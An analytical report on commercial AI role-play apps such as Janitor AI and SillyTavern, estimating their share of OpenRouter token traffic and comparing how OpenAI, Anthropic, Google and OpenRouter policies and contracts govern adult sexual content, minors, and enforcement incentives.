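# Commercial Incentives and the Enforcement of AI Usage Policies on High-Volume Role-Play Customers

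## How role-play apps buy access to AI models

A role-play app lets people converse with invented characters, such as a ship's captain or a rival detective. A large language model, a program trained to continue and answer text, writes the character's side of the conversation. Companion apps are part of the same industry but centre on a lasting relationship with one character. Many of these apps use models run by other companies, which they access through an API (application programming interface) that lets outside software send text to a model and receive a reply. The account holder usually pays by the token, a unit of text roughly three-quarters of an English word long.

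In this report, providers are companies that sell API access. Some are model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which sell access to models they trained. Others are inference hosts, which run models that other companies have released. Apps often reach providers through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which charges a fee to pass requests to many providers through one account.

Providers attach a usage policy to this access, a set of contractual rules on what customers may do with a model. The rules on sexual material involving adults vary by provider, while sexualising minors is forbidden. A provider can enforce its policy with a warning, a filter, a rate limit or a ban, but any of these may reduce the traffic it sells and, if it charges by the token, its income. The question is whether this loss of income, and the risk that a competitor will take the customer, leads providers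 to enforce their policies less than they say they will.

Most role-play is neither sexual nor unlawful. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, groups role-playing games, creative dialogue and adult material into a single "roleplay" category, so it is hard to tell from the label alone whether a given chat breaks a rule. The mix on a particular app can also be very different from that of the whole category. This mix affects a provider's incentive to enforce its policies, because a provider that cuts off an entire app loses the permitted traffic too.

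### Three apps

Janitor AI is a website where users create characters and chat with them. *Kako su trojica mladića izgradila najveću AI platformu za romantične fantazije*, a Forbes Croatia profile of the company, reports that the site has 2.5 million daily users and that their role-play is often explicit romantic fantasy. The company estimates that 70 to 80 percent of its users identify as women.

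SillyTavern is a chat interface for enthusiasts, who connect it to a model of their choice and control in detail how the app assembles each prompt. OpenRouter describes it as "local-first".

Chub AI hosts user-made characters and offers branching chats and image generation. SiliconFlow, an inference host, publishes instructions for connecting its models to Chub AI and notes that the platform also works with OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs. All three apps have ranked in the top five of OpenRouter's *Roleplay Rankings*.

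### The path of one message

When a SillyTavern user with an OpenRouter account types a single line to a character, the app sends much more than that line. For each message, it combines the chat so far, the character description and other standing text into one prompt, according to SillyTavern's *API Connections*. The standing text can include notes on how the story should go and "lorebooks", which are background notes on the invented world. Janitor AI has a similar feature called the custom prompt. JanitorAI's *The Absolute Beginner's Guide to Using a Proxy with Janitor Part Two* describes it as instructions that accompany every reply.

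The layout of the prompt depends on the type of API. A chat-completion API takes a series of messages labelled as coming from the user, the assistant or the system, and the model writes the next one. A text-completion API takes one long string, which the model continues. The app converts the same material into whichever format the API requires.

SillyTavern then sends the prompt to OpenRouter with the name of the chosen model and an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. OpenRouter forwards the request to a provider, which runs the model and returns the reply with a count of the tokens it processed. OpenRouter calculates the cost, deducts it from the user's prepaid credits and passes the reply to SillyTavern, which displays it as the character's next line. An app can also call a provider directly, without going through OpenRouter.

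OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes two practices that bear on enforcement. If one provider returns an error, OpenRouter automatically tries the next, so traffic for a model with several hosts does not depend on any one of them. By default, OpenRouter logs a request's time, model and token counts but not its text. The provider has to receive the text to answer the request, but how long it keeps the text depends on its own policy.

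### Why a chat uses so many tokens

The app has to resend the conversation history with every message because the model works from the prompt it receives. *Context Windows*, a help page from the University of California, Santa Barbara, warns users of ordinary chat models that long conversations quickly use up the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once.

Role-play adds a fixed set of tokens to every message, on top of the conversation history. JanitorAI's *Tokens* separates these "permanent" tokens, such as the personality, scenario and saved memories, from the "temporary" tokens of the conversation. Once the total reaches the memory limit, the oldest messages drop out and the permanent tokens stay.

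A small example shows the size of the effect. The following numbers are illustrative, apart from the length of the permanent text, which sits at the top of the range JanitorAI recommends:

- The character description and other permanent text come to 1,500 tokens.
- The user sends 50 messages of 100 tokens each.
- The model answers each one with 300 tokens.

The first request contains 1,600 input tokens: the permanent text and the user's opening message. The second contains 2,000, since the first message and its reply now form part of the history. Each later request is 400 tokens longer than the one before, and the fiftieth reaches 21,200. With P for the permanent text, u for a user message, r for a reply and n for the number of exchanges, the total input is

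n(P + u) + (u + r) × n(n − 1)/2.

For this chat, the formula gives 570,000 input tokens, and the replies add 15,000 output tokens. The provider has processed 585,000 tokens in total, about 29 times the 20,000 that the user and the model wrote.

The second term grows with the square of the chat's length, so a chat of 100 exchanges would need about 2.1 million input tokens, nearly four times as many as the chat of 50. In practice apps limit the memory. JanitorAI puts the limit of its own model at 8,000 to 9,000 tokens, and for outside models it recommends a setting of 16,384. Applying such limits to the same chat gives these totals:

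| Memory limit (tokens) | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total | Multiple of the conversation's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 570,000 | 15,000 | 585,000 | 29 |
| 16,384 | about 539,000 | 15,000 | about 554,000 | 28 |
| 8,000 | about 346,000 | 15,000 | about 361,000 | 18 |

Even with the tightest limit, input makes up about 96 percent of the total. Once a chat reaches the limit, every message costs the maximum, so a user who keeps one story going for weeks pays for a nearly full window each time. Rerolls add to the cost because the app sends the prompt again whenever a user asks for another version of a reply, so JanitorAI advises users to avoid excessive rerolling on paid models.

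A token count is only a rough guide to a provider's income, because providers usually set different prices for input and output, and some requests bring in no token revenue. OpenRouter offers free versions of some models with a daily cap on requests, and JanitorAI's *The Absolute Beginner's Guide to Using a Proxy with Janitor Part One* starts newcomers on one of them. Chutes, an inference host that JanitorAI recommends to users on a budget, has sold monthly subscriptions with a daily allowance of requests. Under a flat fee, a heavy user uses more of the host's computing time without paying more. If the host bans that user, it loses the subscription but may save money overall, which reverses the incentive under per-token billing.

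### Whose account a provider can close

The API customer is the person or company whose account pays for the requests, and the effect of a ban depends on who that is. Role-play traffic reaches providers under three arrangements, and an app may use more than one.

In the simplest arrangement, the app company holds the API account and charges its users separately. Janitor AI partly adopted this arrangement in 2026 with its *janitor+ Router*, which lets subscribers use outside models without their own API key. Subscribers pay Janitor AI per token from a wallet on the site, and Janitor AI owes the supplier for the usage. If the supplier suspends that account, every Router user immediately loses access to the supplier's models. The supplier loses all the income from the account, but it is dealing with one identifiable business and can demand a filter or an age check before resorting to a ban.

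To use SillyTavern, each user opens an account with a provider or an aggregator, buys credits and pastes their own API key into the app. The user is therefore the API customer, and the provider has no SillyTavern account to close. A ban removes one person's access and costs the provider that person's spending. Everyone else can keep using the app, and the banned user can enter a key from another provider.

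Janitor AI supports this arrangement as well. Its guides explain how to buy access from DeepSeek directly, from OpenRouter or from Chutes, and the company describes Router as an alternative to such setups, "not as a forced migration". Users who want neither can stay on JLLM, Janitor AI's free house model and the default. Chub AI also offers both house and outside models. According to *CHUB AI*, an anonymous community setup guide, users can choose the platform's own models, some of which require a subscription, or enter keys for outside ones.

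User-supplied keys also make it harder to call an app a "large customer". Whichever account pays, OpenRouter credits traffic to an app using a header, a short label that the app's software attaches to each request. According to OpenRouter's *App Attribution*, the label contains the app's web address, and apps that do not send it do not appear in the rankings. Janitor AI can therefore top a public ranking while many individual users pay for the tokens credited to it. A provider wanting to act against the whole app would have to recognise its requests by the label, which the app could stop sending, or by patterns in the prompts.

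The third kind of customer is an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which can hold a single account with a provider while carrying the traffic of many people and businesses. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) cites a figure of 8 million OpenRouter users as of May 2026. In August the payments company Stripe confirmed that it was buying OpenRouter, a deal that The Indian Express' *Stripe to buy OpenRouter* presents as part of a wider move by payment firms into AI. Fully banning such an account over role-play would also cut off programmers, businesses and everyone else who reaches the provider through it.

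OpenRouter gives the providers it lists a narrower option, a dedicated channel for reporting accounts that abuse their service. Providers then depend partly on what OpenRouter does with the report. SillyTavern tells its users that OpenRouter has "No enforced moderation, unless required by the LLM vendor". If that is accurate, how strictly OpenRouter users are moderated depends largely on what the model's vendor requires.

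The arrangements can also overlap. OpenRouter lets customers attach their own provider keys, so requests pass through the aggregator but run on an account the customer holds with the provider. The provider can then close that account without affecting the rest of OpenRouter's traffic.

The effect of these bans also depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is available only through its developer or licensed partners, so the developer can make it hard to reach by withdrawing access. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model. DeepSeek sells access to its own open-weight models, but so do other hosts, and a user whom DeepSeek bans can get a DeepSeek model from Chutes with a different API key and address. The new host then receives the income, and the role-play continues much as before.

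Some users don't need a provider, because SillyTavern can connect to open-weight models that run on their own computers, free and without a content filter. Setup can be difficult, the downloads are tens of gigabytes and, according to SillyTavern, most of these models are weaker than the ones providers sell.

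## How much API traffic is role-play

In 2025 role-play was the second-largest use of AI models on OpenRouter, after programming. Around the start of 2026 Janitor AI was the biggest named app on the service, but by September 2026 it had dropped to fifteenth, far behind coding tools and general agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on a computer). The amount of role-play had not fallen, but other traffic had grown much faster.

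Most of the public evidence comes from the study of OpenRouter's 2025 traffic and the rankings on OpenRouter's website. The study does not directly measure role-play's share of all tokens, and the rankings mix daily, weekly and monthly totals without always labelling them.

### How the 2025 study classified traffic

Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. They had metadata for billions of requests, such as the time, the model and the number of tokens, but did not see any conversations.

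The study used OpenRouter's existing labels to work out what people were using the models for. OpenRouter randomly samples about 0.25 percent of prompts and responses. A Google text-classification service reads up to the first 1,000 characters of each sampled prompt and returns a subject, such as "Roleplaying Games", with a confidence score. The study excluded labels that scored below 0.5 and grouped the rest into broad categories, one of which is role-play. Consistent labels only go back to May 2025, so the category results describe the second half of that year better than the first.

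The classifier's 1,000-character limit is roughly 250 tokens. In role-play, the character description and other permanent text can run to 1,500 tokens and usually come before the conversation, so the classifier probably reads the start of a character description and none of the chat. This should be enough to recognise role-play, but it is a poor guide to what happens in the story. For example, a chat with an innocuous character can turn explicit after 20 messages, while a character with an explicit description may be used for a murder mystery.

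The sample is also limited to users who agreed to share data in return for lower prices. People who write explicit material may be less willing to do that, but hobbyists who pay for their own tokens have a good reason to take the discount. The study gives no way to tell which effect is larger.

Aubakirova and colleagues count adult content as role-play in the PDF of the study but list "Adult" as a separate category in the web version. Both versions give adult content as 15.4 percent of role-play tokens, which makes sense only if role-play includes it, so the PDF probably describes the data correctly.

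### Role-play's share of tokens in 2025

Role-play made up about 52 percent of the tokens that open-weight models processed. Programming came next, with 15 to 20 percent. Within role-play, nearly 60 percent of tokens fell under role-playing games, 15.6 percent under resources for writers and 15.4 percent under adult content.

Across open and closed models together, however, programming exceeded 50 percent of tokens by late 2025, up from about 11 percent early in the year, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. The 11 percent figure is doubtful because it predates the consistent labels, but the late-2025 figure does not have this problem.

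The study does not give role-play's share of all tokens, though its other results allow a rough estimate:

1. Open-weight models handled about one-third of all tokens by late 2025.
2. Role-play was 52 percent of that third, or about 17 percent of all tokens.
3. Closed models served 42 percent of role-play in the most recent weeks of the study, which leaves 58 percent for open-weight models. The 17 percent is therefore only 58 percent of the total.

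Role-play's share of all tokens ≈ (1/3 × 0.52) ÷ 0.58 ≈ 30 percent.

The main weakness of this estimate is that its inputs cover different periods. The 52 percent covers several months, while the other two figures are from late 2025. The market also changed during that time. In May 2025, closed models still served about 70 percent of role-play. Small changes to the inputs noticeably change the result. The paper also gives the open-weight share as "roughly 30%", which would lower the estimate to 27 percent. Its full-year average of just under 27 percent would lower the estimate to 24 percent.

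Most of the paper's charts also leave out prompts that fit no category. If the 52 percent excludes those prompts, role-play's real share is lower than any of these figures. A fair estimate seems to be between 20 and 30 percent.

Two other results are consistent with that range. Programming is above 50 percent, which leaves room for role-play at 30 percent but not much more, since science, translation and other uses also take up a share. The authors also describe role-play's volume as "nearly rivaling programming", but they base this on a chart with logarithmic axes, where one category can be twice the size of another and still appear close to it.

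If role-play was 30 percent of all tokens and 15.4 percent of role-play was adult content, then adult role-play made up about 4.6 percent of all tokens. This figure is very approximate because of how the classifier works.

Role-play was much more important to some model developers than to others. Role-play, casual chat and similar entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of the OpenRouter traffic for DeepSeek's models. For Anthropic's Claude models, programming and technology made up more than 80 percent, and role-play was a very small share. A strict ban on role-play would have removed very little of Anthropic's OpenRouter traffic but most of the traffic for DeepSeek's models, although DeepSeek would have shared that loss with other companies that host them.

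### Rankings of individual apps

OpenRouter's role-play list of 25 May 2026 ranks Janitor AI first with 31.2 billion tokens and SillyTavern second with 8.53 billion. The 18 apps on the list total about 63 billion. The list does not give a time period, but comparison with other pages shows that these are single-day totals.

SillyTavern's figures most clearly suggest that OpenRouter's rankings show daily totals. On 21 May, OpenRouter's *Entertainment Rankings* listed it at 7.84 billion tokens. A day later, a mirror copy of OpenRouter's *SillyTavern* page listed 235 billion for the last 30 days, or 7.83 billion a day. In OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* of 23 March, the general agent OpenClaw similarly has 671 billion tokens in the main ranking and 4.97 trillion for the week, or about 710 billion a day.

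Confusing these periods can make role-play look far smaller than it is. Codesota's *Who burns the most on LLM inference* (2026), an independent snapshot of OpenRouter's app pages from 24 August, ranks Janitor AI 25th globally, with 37.0 billion tokens. Hermes Agent, Nous Research's general agent, is first with 41.29 trillion. On those numbers, Janitor AI used less than 0.1 percent as many tokens as Hermes Agent.

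However, Codesota appears to have combined 30-day totals for the largest apps with one-day totals for Janitor AI and many others. A mirror copy of OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* from 7 September shows how this could happen. It lists Hermes Agent with 49.5 trillion tokens among the most popular apps but 1.38 trillion in the one-day global ranking, where Janitor AI has 38.3 billion, or about 2.8 percent as many. Dividing Codesota's figure for Hermes Agent by 30 gives almost the same ratio, 2.7 percent.

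The daily rankings show how role-play apps changed through the year. The last two columns of this table give the combined total for the role-play apps among OpenRouter's 20 largest apps and compare it with the total for all 20.

| Date in 2026 | Largest app (tokens that day) | Janitor AI | Role-play apps in the top 20 | Share of top-20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About early January | Janitor AI (50.2 billion) | 1st, 50.2 billion | 80 billion | 30% |
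| 29 January | Kilo Code (99.7 billion) | 4th, 35.7 billion | 83 billion | 21% |
| 23 March | OpenClaw (671 billion) | 5th, 29.7 billion | 81 billion | 7% |
| 7 September | Hermes Agent (1.38 trillion) | 15th, 38.3 billion | 130 billion | 3% |

These sums include ISEKAI ZERO, an adventure app that OpenRouter classes as a game, and Hello Minds, which it lists under role-play, personal agents and creative writing. Without them, the September share would be 1 percent. The top 20 leaves out smaller role-play apps, so the table shows the trend better than the total.

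The early January date is an estimate. The copy of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* that lists Janitor AI first was saved in March, but its contents must be older. It doesn't include OpenClaw, which OpenRouter ranked first on 7 February with 140 billion tokens. It also lists Kilo Code, a coding tool, at 46.2 billion tokens, less than half the 99.7 billion listed on 29 January. These differences and the models on the page suggest that the rankings date from around the start of the year.

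Most of the next few places after Janitor AI belong to coding tools, so a role-play filter does not explain its first place. Two views of the rankings from the end of January also suggest that the filters did not affect the app list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 2.67 trillion tokens in one view of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* and 117 billion in a daily view, while Kilo Code has 104 billion in both.

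Janitor AI did lead, but narrowly and on a single day. If that day fell during the New Year holidays, when many programmers were off work, role-play's share may have been higher than usual. The 30 percent share in the table matches the 2025 study's estimate, which is encouraging, but the top 20 apps are only part of OpenRouter's traffic and the close match may be partly luck.

After January, role-play's share fell because the other apps grew. The 20 largest apps used about 269 billion tokens on the January day and 3.8 trillion on the September day, roughly 14 times as many. Part of the increase came from cheaper models. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Sacra, links a near-tripling of OpenRouter's token volume since March to the spread of Chinese open-weight models.

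SillyTavern's own figures show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In May it had 235 billion tokens over 30 days and ranked 20th. A later version of OpenRouter's *SillyTavern* page, which includes a DeepSeek model dated 17 October, lists 422 billion tokens, about 80 percent more, but a rank of 41st.

New role-play apps can still grow quickly. Craft, which lets users build and play role-playing games, joined OpenRouter in May 2026. As of 5 November, OpenRouter's *Craft* page listed 606 billion tokens for the app, apparently for the past month. That ranked it third among role-play apps but only 44th overall.

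### Tokens and requests

Ranking apps by tokens favours those that send very long prompts. Codesota also counted requests, and dividing tokens by requests gives about 98,000 tokens per request for Hermes Agent and 16,000 for Janitor AI. The Janitor AI figure is close to the site's recommended memory setting of 16,384 tokens, which suggests that the token and request counts cover the same period.

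Role-play looks considerably larger when measured by requests rather than tokens. Hermes Agent sent 422.4 million requests over 30 days, or about 14 million a day, while Janitor AI sent 2.3 million a day. Janitor AI therefore sent about 16 percent as many requests as Hermes Agent, but less than 3 percent as many tokens. If a provider checks each request for violations, role-play would account for more of that work than one would expect from the token rankings.

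### Why the category is larger than its apps

OpenRouter also ranks the models that people use for role-play, and these totals look far too high compared with the app list. In an 8 May mirror copy of OpenRouter's *Best AI Models for Roleplay (RP) and Creative Writing* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 leads with 430 billion tokens, or 23.4 percent of the category. That share implies a category total of about 1.84 trillion tokens, roughly 29 times the 63 billion for the listed role-play apps.

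The page also has a second list of models with even larger totals, but those cover every kind of use. OpenRouter explains this more clearly in a November version, *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage*, which says these models are ranked by all the tokens they processed over the past seven days. In May, the top model on this list was a Tencent model with 4.11 trillion tokens, which was not among the nine named in the role-play leaderboard.

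The 1.84 trillion tokens seem to be role-play alone, but they must cover more than a single day. DeepSeek V3.2 processed 889 billion tokens for all uses in a week, an average of 127 billion a day, which is much less than the 430 billion on the leaderboard.

A month is possible but unlikely, because it would put the entire category at about 61 billion tokens a day, slightly less than the listed role-play apps alone used. That would leave no tokens for private apps or for ISEKAI ZERO, which used 26.8 billion tokens on 21 May and is not on the role-play list.

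The figure fits best as a weekly total, which would put the category's average at about 262 billion tokens a day, roughly four times the total for the listed apps. Apps that stay out of the public rankings, people who use the API without a named app, and games such as ISEKAI ZERO could account for the difference. The 2025 study suggests a similar amount. Aubakirova and colleagues put OpenRouter's traffic at more than 1 trillion tokens a day in late November 2025, and 30 percent of 1 trillion is 300 billion.

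On this reading, role-play used about as many tokens in May 2026 as it had six months earlier, but its share had more than halved. The ten models in the all-use list alone processed 14.2 trillion tokens that week, so role-play made up at most 13 percent of OpenRouter's total.

By September the share was probably even lower. The ten largest models in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) processed about 80 trillion tokens, apparently in the week to 9 September. The five biggest entertainment apps, all of which offer some form of role-play, used about 159 billion tokens a day at that time, or 1.1 trillion a week, which is less than 1.5 percent of the ten models' total. In May the category was about three times the size of the listed role-play apps and ISEKAI ZERO combined. If the same ratio held in September, role-play would be around 4 percent.

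Role-play's share of traffic varies widely between models. If the May leaderboard covers a week, role-play made up 48 percent of DeepSeek V3.2's tokens on OpenRouter, compared with 14 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 6 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A company hosting DeepSeek V3.2 could have had a lot of role-play traffic to lose in May, even though role-play was by then a small part of OpenRouter's total traffic.

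A single app can account for a small share of a model's traffic. Craft's most-used model in November was GLM 5.3 Flash, made by the Chinese developer Z.ai, with 216 billion tokens over the month. OpenRouter's customers together used about 12.4 trillion tokens a week on that model, so Craft accounted for about 0.4 percent of its OpenRouter traffic. SillyTavern's users spread their tokens over 501 models, with about 11 percent going to the most popular, Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

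### What OpenRouter's figures leave out

OpenRouter excludes requests that users or apps keep private, and it warns that its rankings do not describe the whole market or usage on a provider's own API. Comparisons between apps are also approximate, according to a mirror copy of *Top apps by token usage*, OpenRouter's documentation for the app data. Each provider counts tokens with its own software, so the same text can produce different totals on different models.

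Much more API traffic runs outside OpenRouter than on it. OpenAI's API averaged about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. If OpenRouter handled close to 1 trillion a day the following month, OpenAI's volume was more than eight times as large. OpenRouter's data cannot show how much of OpenAI's traffic was role-play.

Role-play was probably a smaller share of the wider API market than the 30 percent estimated for OpenRouter. An aggregator suits role-players particularly well because they can try many models with one account and do not have to give their details to each provider. Large businesses have more reason to buy directly from a provider, and they mostly use models for other things. Some role-play also bypasses OpenRouter, but it would take a great deal of direct role-play to match OpenRouter's share.

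The rankings can omit much of an app's traffic. Janitor AI sent about 2.3 million requests a day through OpenRouter in August 2026, while Forbes Croatia reported 2.5 million daily users. That is less than one request per user, when a single chat can easily take dozens. Most of the site's conversations must therefore go to its own model or to providers that users pay directly.

The company's Router makes the rankings even harder to interpret, because it is unclear whether OpenRouter's app list includes any of Router's traffic. Janitor AI's listed traffic fell from 50.2 billion tokens a day in January to 29.7 billion in March, which could mean that people were using the site less or that they were reaching models by another route.

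Providers' figures do not include role-play on models that users run on their own computers or on companion apps that run their own models. Together these could add a great deal to total role-play, but they are not API traffic, so no outside provider earns money from them or has to decide whether to cut them off.

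## What the rules on sexual content and minors say

Anthropic's rules ban sexual fiction about adults, while the wording of OpenAI's rules suggests they do not. Both companies ban sexual material about minors. Both let API customers build products for teenagers, which Google forbids. The contracts make the account holder responsible for breaches but mostly let the provider decide whether to act.

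### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies compare

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* cover apps built on the companies' APIs as well as their own chatbots. Anthropic's current version takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's takes effect on 20 November.

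| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual fiction about adults | No general ban, but no sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content | Banned |
| Sexualising minors | Banned, with no exception for fiction | Banned, explicitly including fiction and role-play |
| Apps for under-18s | Allowed by implication, without sexual or graphic content | Allowed with extra safeguards |
| Who checks ages | The app has to keep sexual content from minors, by a method of its choice | The app, with age verification as one suggested safeguard |

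### Sexual fiction about adults

Anthropic bans any depiction of sexual intercourse or sex acts, content about fetishes or fantasies, and "erotic chats". The ban applies to every customer and every use and has no exception for fiction, so read literally, it would cover a single sex scene in a long romance novel. Anthropic may have left out such an exception deliberately, since its rules on impersonation do exempt clearly disclosed fiction.

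An older Anthropic policy already prohibited "pornographic content or content meant for sexual gratification", including descriptions of sex acts, and also listed erotic chats. The current wording drops the reference to gratification, which makes it harder for a customer to defend a scene as literary.

A role-play company can still be an Anthropic customer, because the policy does not exclude any line of business as such. A murder-mystery app would comply. Janitor AI's users often write explicit romance, which the company would have to send to another model.

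OpenAI prohibits "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content" but has no general rule against sexual text about adults. The October version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) took the same approach. It is less clear how the ban on sexual violence applies to fiction. The ban appears alongside threats and terrorism in a list of harms to people, which suggests that OpenAI mainly has real victims in mind. But the list does not exempt fiction, so a dark romance with a coercive scene might or might not be allowed.

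A model's refusal is poor evidence of what the contract allows. OpenAI does not promise to support every use its policy permits, so its model may refuse to write a permitted scene. Anthropic tells customers that a blocked reply does not by itself mean they broke a rule.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products in many of the same markets, so their different rules on adult fiction look like business choices rather than legal requirements. Role-play makes up a very small share of Claude's traffic on OpenRouter, but this does not explain Anthropic's rule, since a ban on explicit chats would itself drive role-players to other models.

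### Minors as characters

Anthropic forbids customers to sexualise minors, "including in fictional settings or via roleplay with the model". It also bans role-play that promotes paedophilic relationships. It defines a minor as anyone under 18, whatever the local law or age of consent.

OpenAI's policy is less explicit about fiction. Its 2025 version banned "underaged sexual or violent roleplay", which could mean role-play about minors or role-play by them. The 2026 version places that phrase under teenagers' use of the products, which suggests it means role-play by minors. It also lists "sexualizing children" as a separate prohibited use. This probably covers fictional children too, because OpenAI makes no exception for them.

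The 2025 policy already prohibited sexualising anyone under 18, so the change only adds detail to that rule. OpenAI describes it as a clarification in *We're updating our Usage Policies*.

Neither policy explains how to determine a fictional character's age. A character description may give an age of 19 while the rest of the text portrays a schoolchild, or it may give no age at all. An app that checks only the stated age could miss the first case, and the provider has to use its own judgement in both.

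### Minors as users

A role-play app can break the rules on minors even if every character is an adult. OpenAI prohibits exposing minors to sexual content, so an app that offers adult fiction has to keep teenagers away from it. The usage policy does not specify how, which leaves open whether users can confirm their age by ticking a box or must show identification.

OpenAI expects some developers to serve teenagers. In March 2026 it released sample safety policies for such apps, covering topics that include romantic and violent role-play, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026). It presented them as a starting point. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* similarly makes developers responsible for their users' compliance with the law, but most of its detailed advice, such as user reporting tools and risk assessments, is optional.

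Anthropic limits its own consumer products to adults but lets API customers serve minors. It has allowed this since June 2024, when the changes in *Updating our Usage Policy* took effect. Customers must add safeguards, but Anthropic leaves much of the design to them on the grounds that they know best how people use their products. The safeguards "may include" age verification, among other measures.

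Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* divides responsibility the same way for every app, including those meant only for adults. Anthropic trains its models to refuse and monitors its API, while the developer of any app, small or large, has the same basic duty to put safeguards in place for the risks of its own product.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, are stricter. They require the API user to be an adult and forbid using the API in any app that is directed at under-18s or "likely to be accessed" by them. The "likely to be accessed" test depends on the app's probable audience, so an adults-only label may not be enough if the site is popular with teenagers. The terms would also exclude an innocent adventure game for 15-year-olds, which OpenAI and Anthropic could allow.

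OpenRouter raised its minimum age from 13 to 18 and removed the option of parental consent, a change that ConductAtlas recorded on 1 September 2026. Under OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 31 August, users confirm that they are at least 18 by accepting the contract.

The change may also affect apps that buy through OpenRouter. The terms require an app's "customers" to follow OpenRouter's agreement, which includes the age limit. On a strict reading, an app could use Claude to serve teenagers if it bought access directly from Anthropic, but not if it bought access through OpenRouter.

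### How responsibility passes down the contract chain

When an app company buys access directly, its contract with the provider covers what its users do. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require both the customer and its users to follow the usage policy, and make the customer responsible for all activity on its account. OpenAI's *Business terms* also hold the customer responsible for anyone who reaches the API through its app. So if a user of a role-play site breaks the rules, the provider can raise it with the site.

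Anthropic's contract also requires customers to answer reasonable questions about who they are and how they use the service. This helps when Anthropic sees suspicious traffic but does not know what the app is for.

The contract also shifts some of the financial risk. If a third party sues Anthropic over a use that broke the policy, the customer has to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. Anthropic normally caps each side's liability at the customer's last 12 months of fees, but the cap does not apply here. There are limits to this protection:

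- The customer does not have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law or wilful misconduct.
- The promise is worth only what the customer can afford, which may be very little for a small app or a hobbyist.

App makers that reach models through an aggregator such as OpenRouter are bound by an additional contract. OpenRouter's customers agree, on behalf of themselves and their own customers, "to comply with the applicable terms for each Model". They are also "solely responsible" for any violation by themselves, their authorized users and their customers. OpenRouter therefore does not need its own rule on adult fiction. A chat that Anthropic prohibits also breaches OpenRouter's terms if it runs on Claude, but the same chat may be acceptable on another model.

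Large customers get much the same terms. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (22 June 2026) makes the customer solely responsible for breaches of a model's terms and lets OpenRouter end the contract immediately over a prohibited use. The customer has 30 days to fix other serious breaches. Enterprise customers commit to a minimum annual spend, but the standard agreement does not give them looser content rules in return.

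The chain of responsibility is shorter when users supply their own API keys. Suppose someone uses SillyTavern to write an explicit scene between adults with Claude. If the key comes from Anthropic, the user has broken Anthropic's terms directly. If it comes from OpenRouter, the user has broken OpenRouter's terms as well. An app company would have been responsible for the scene if it had supplied the access.

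User-supplied keys can also create a problem unrelated to the content of the chat. OpenAI forbids customers from making their account credentials available to third parties. SillyTavern users can keep the key on their own computer, but Janitor AI users paste theirs into another company's website. Pasting an OpenAI key there could be a breach under a strict reading of the rule.

From 20 November 2026, OpenAI will also require prior approval for any "model-access intermediary platform" that lets others use OpenAI's models directly. An aggregator like OpenRouter appears to fit that description. Ordinary apps do not need approval merely because they use an OpenAI model for their own features.

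Janitor AI's Router would be a harder case if it offered OpenAI models, because it sells access to outside models as an aggregator does, but within an app for chatting with characters. Requiring approval for resale would let OpenAI ask about moderation before the traffic starts, when refusing a customer costs it less than cutting one off later. Anthropic already forbids customers to resell its service without express approval.

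### Open-weight models

A developer cannot withdraw access to an open-weight model that someone else hosts, so its main tool for enforcing rules is the licence, the legal permission to copy and use the model's parameters.

Some licences put almost no conditions on that permission. DeepSeek released V3.2, one of the most popular models for role-play on OpenRouter in May 2026, under the MIT licence. This standard software licence lets anyone use the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. It does not require a host to ban sexual content, check ages or pass any usage policy on to its customers. Any such obligations come from the law, the host's other contracts and its own choices.

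A developer can set further conditions in its licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3 includes an acceptable use policy that bans the exploitation of children, and a company that offers a service based on the model has to pass on a copy of the licence. Meta can withdraw permission to use the model if the company breaks the conditions.

Even a strict licence does not let the developer see the host's traffic or switch off its copy of the model. The developer would have to learn of the breach, gather evidence and, if the host ignored the developer, go to court, while the host kept the income. The developer has little direct financial reason to pursue such a case, because it was not selling those tokens.

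Several hosts may offer the same open-weight model under different rules. OpenRouter requires users to follow the terms of both the model and the provider. It switches providers after an error, so a conversation can move to a host with different rules between messages without the user choosing it. Users can avoid unexpected rules only by checking the terms of every host that might receive the request.

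### What providers can do and what they have to do

Providers have given themselves wide powers to act on breaches but have promised very little about using them. Anthropic "may" warn a customer or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate its access. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service or other people, and customers can appeal.

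OpenRouter disclaims a duty more directly. It says it is "under no obligation to edit or control Inputs", although it may screen or block them. It can suspend a customer's access to a model if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the model's terms, or if the provider asks.

The policies are worded more firmly on child sexual abuse. Anthropic says it "will" report such material to the relevant authorities when it detects it, and OpenAI says it reports it too. US law requires some of this reporting, and OpenRouter acknowledges that its disclaimers do not remove its own legal duties. But these commitments cover only material that a company has found, and they do not specify how hard it must look or how quickly it must close the account involved.

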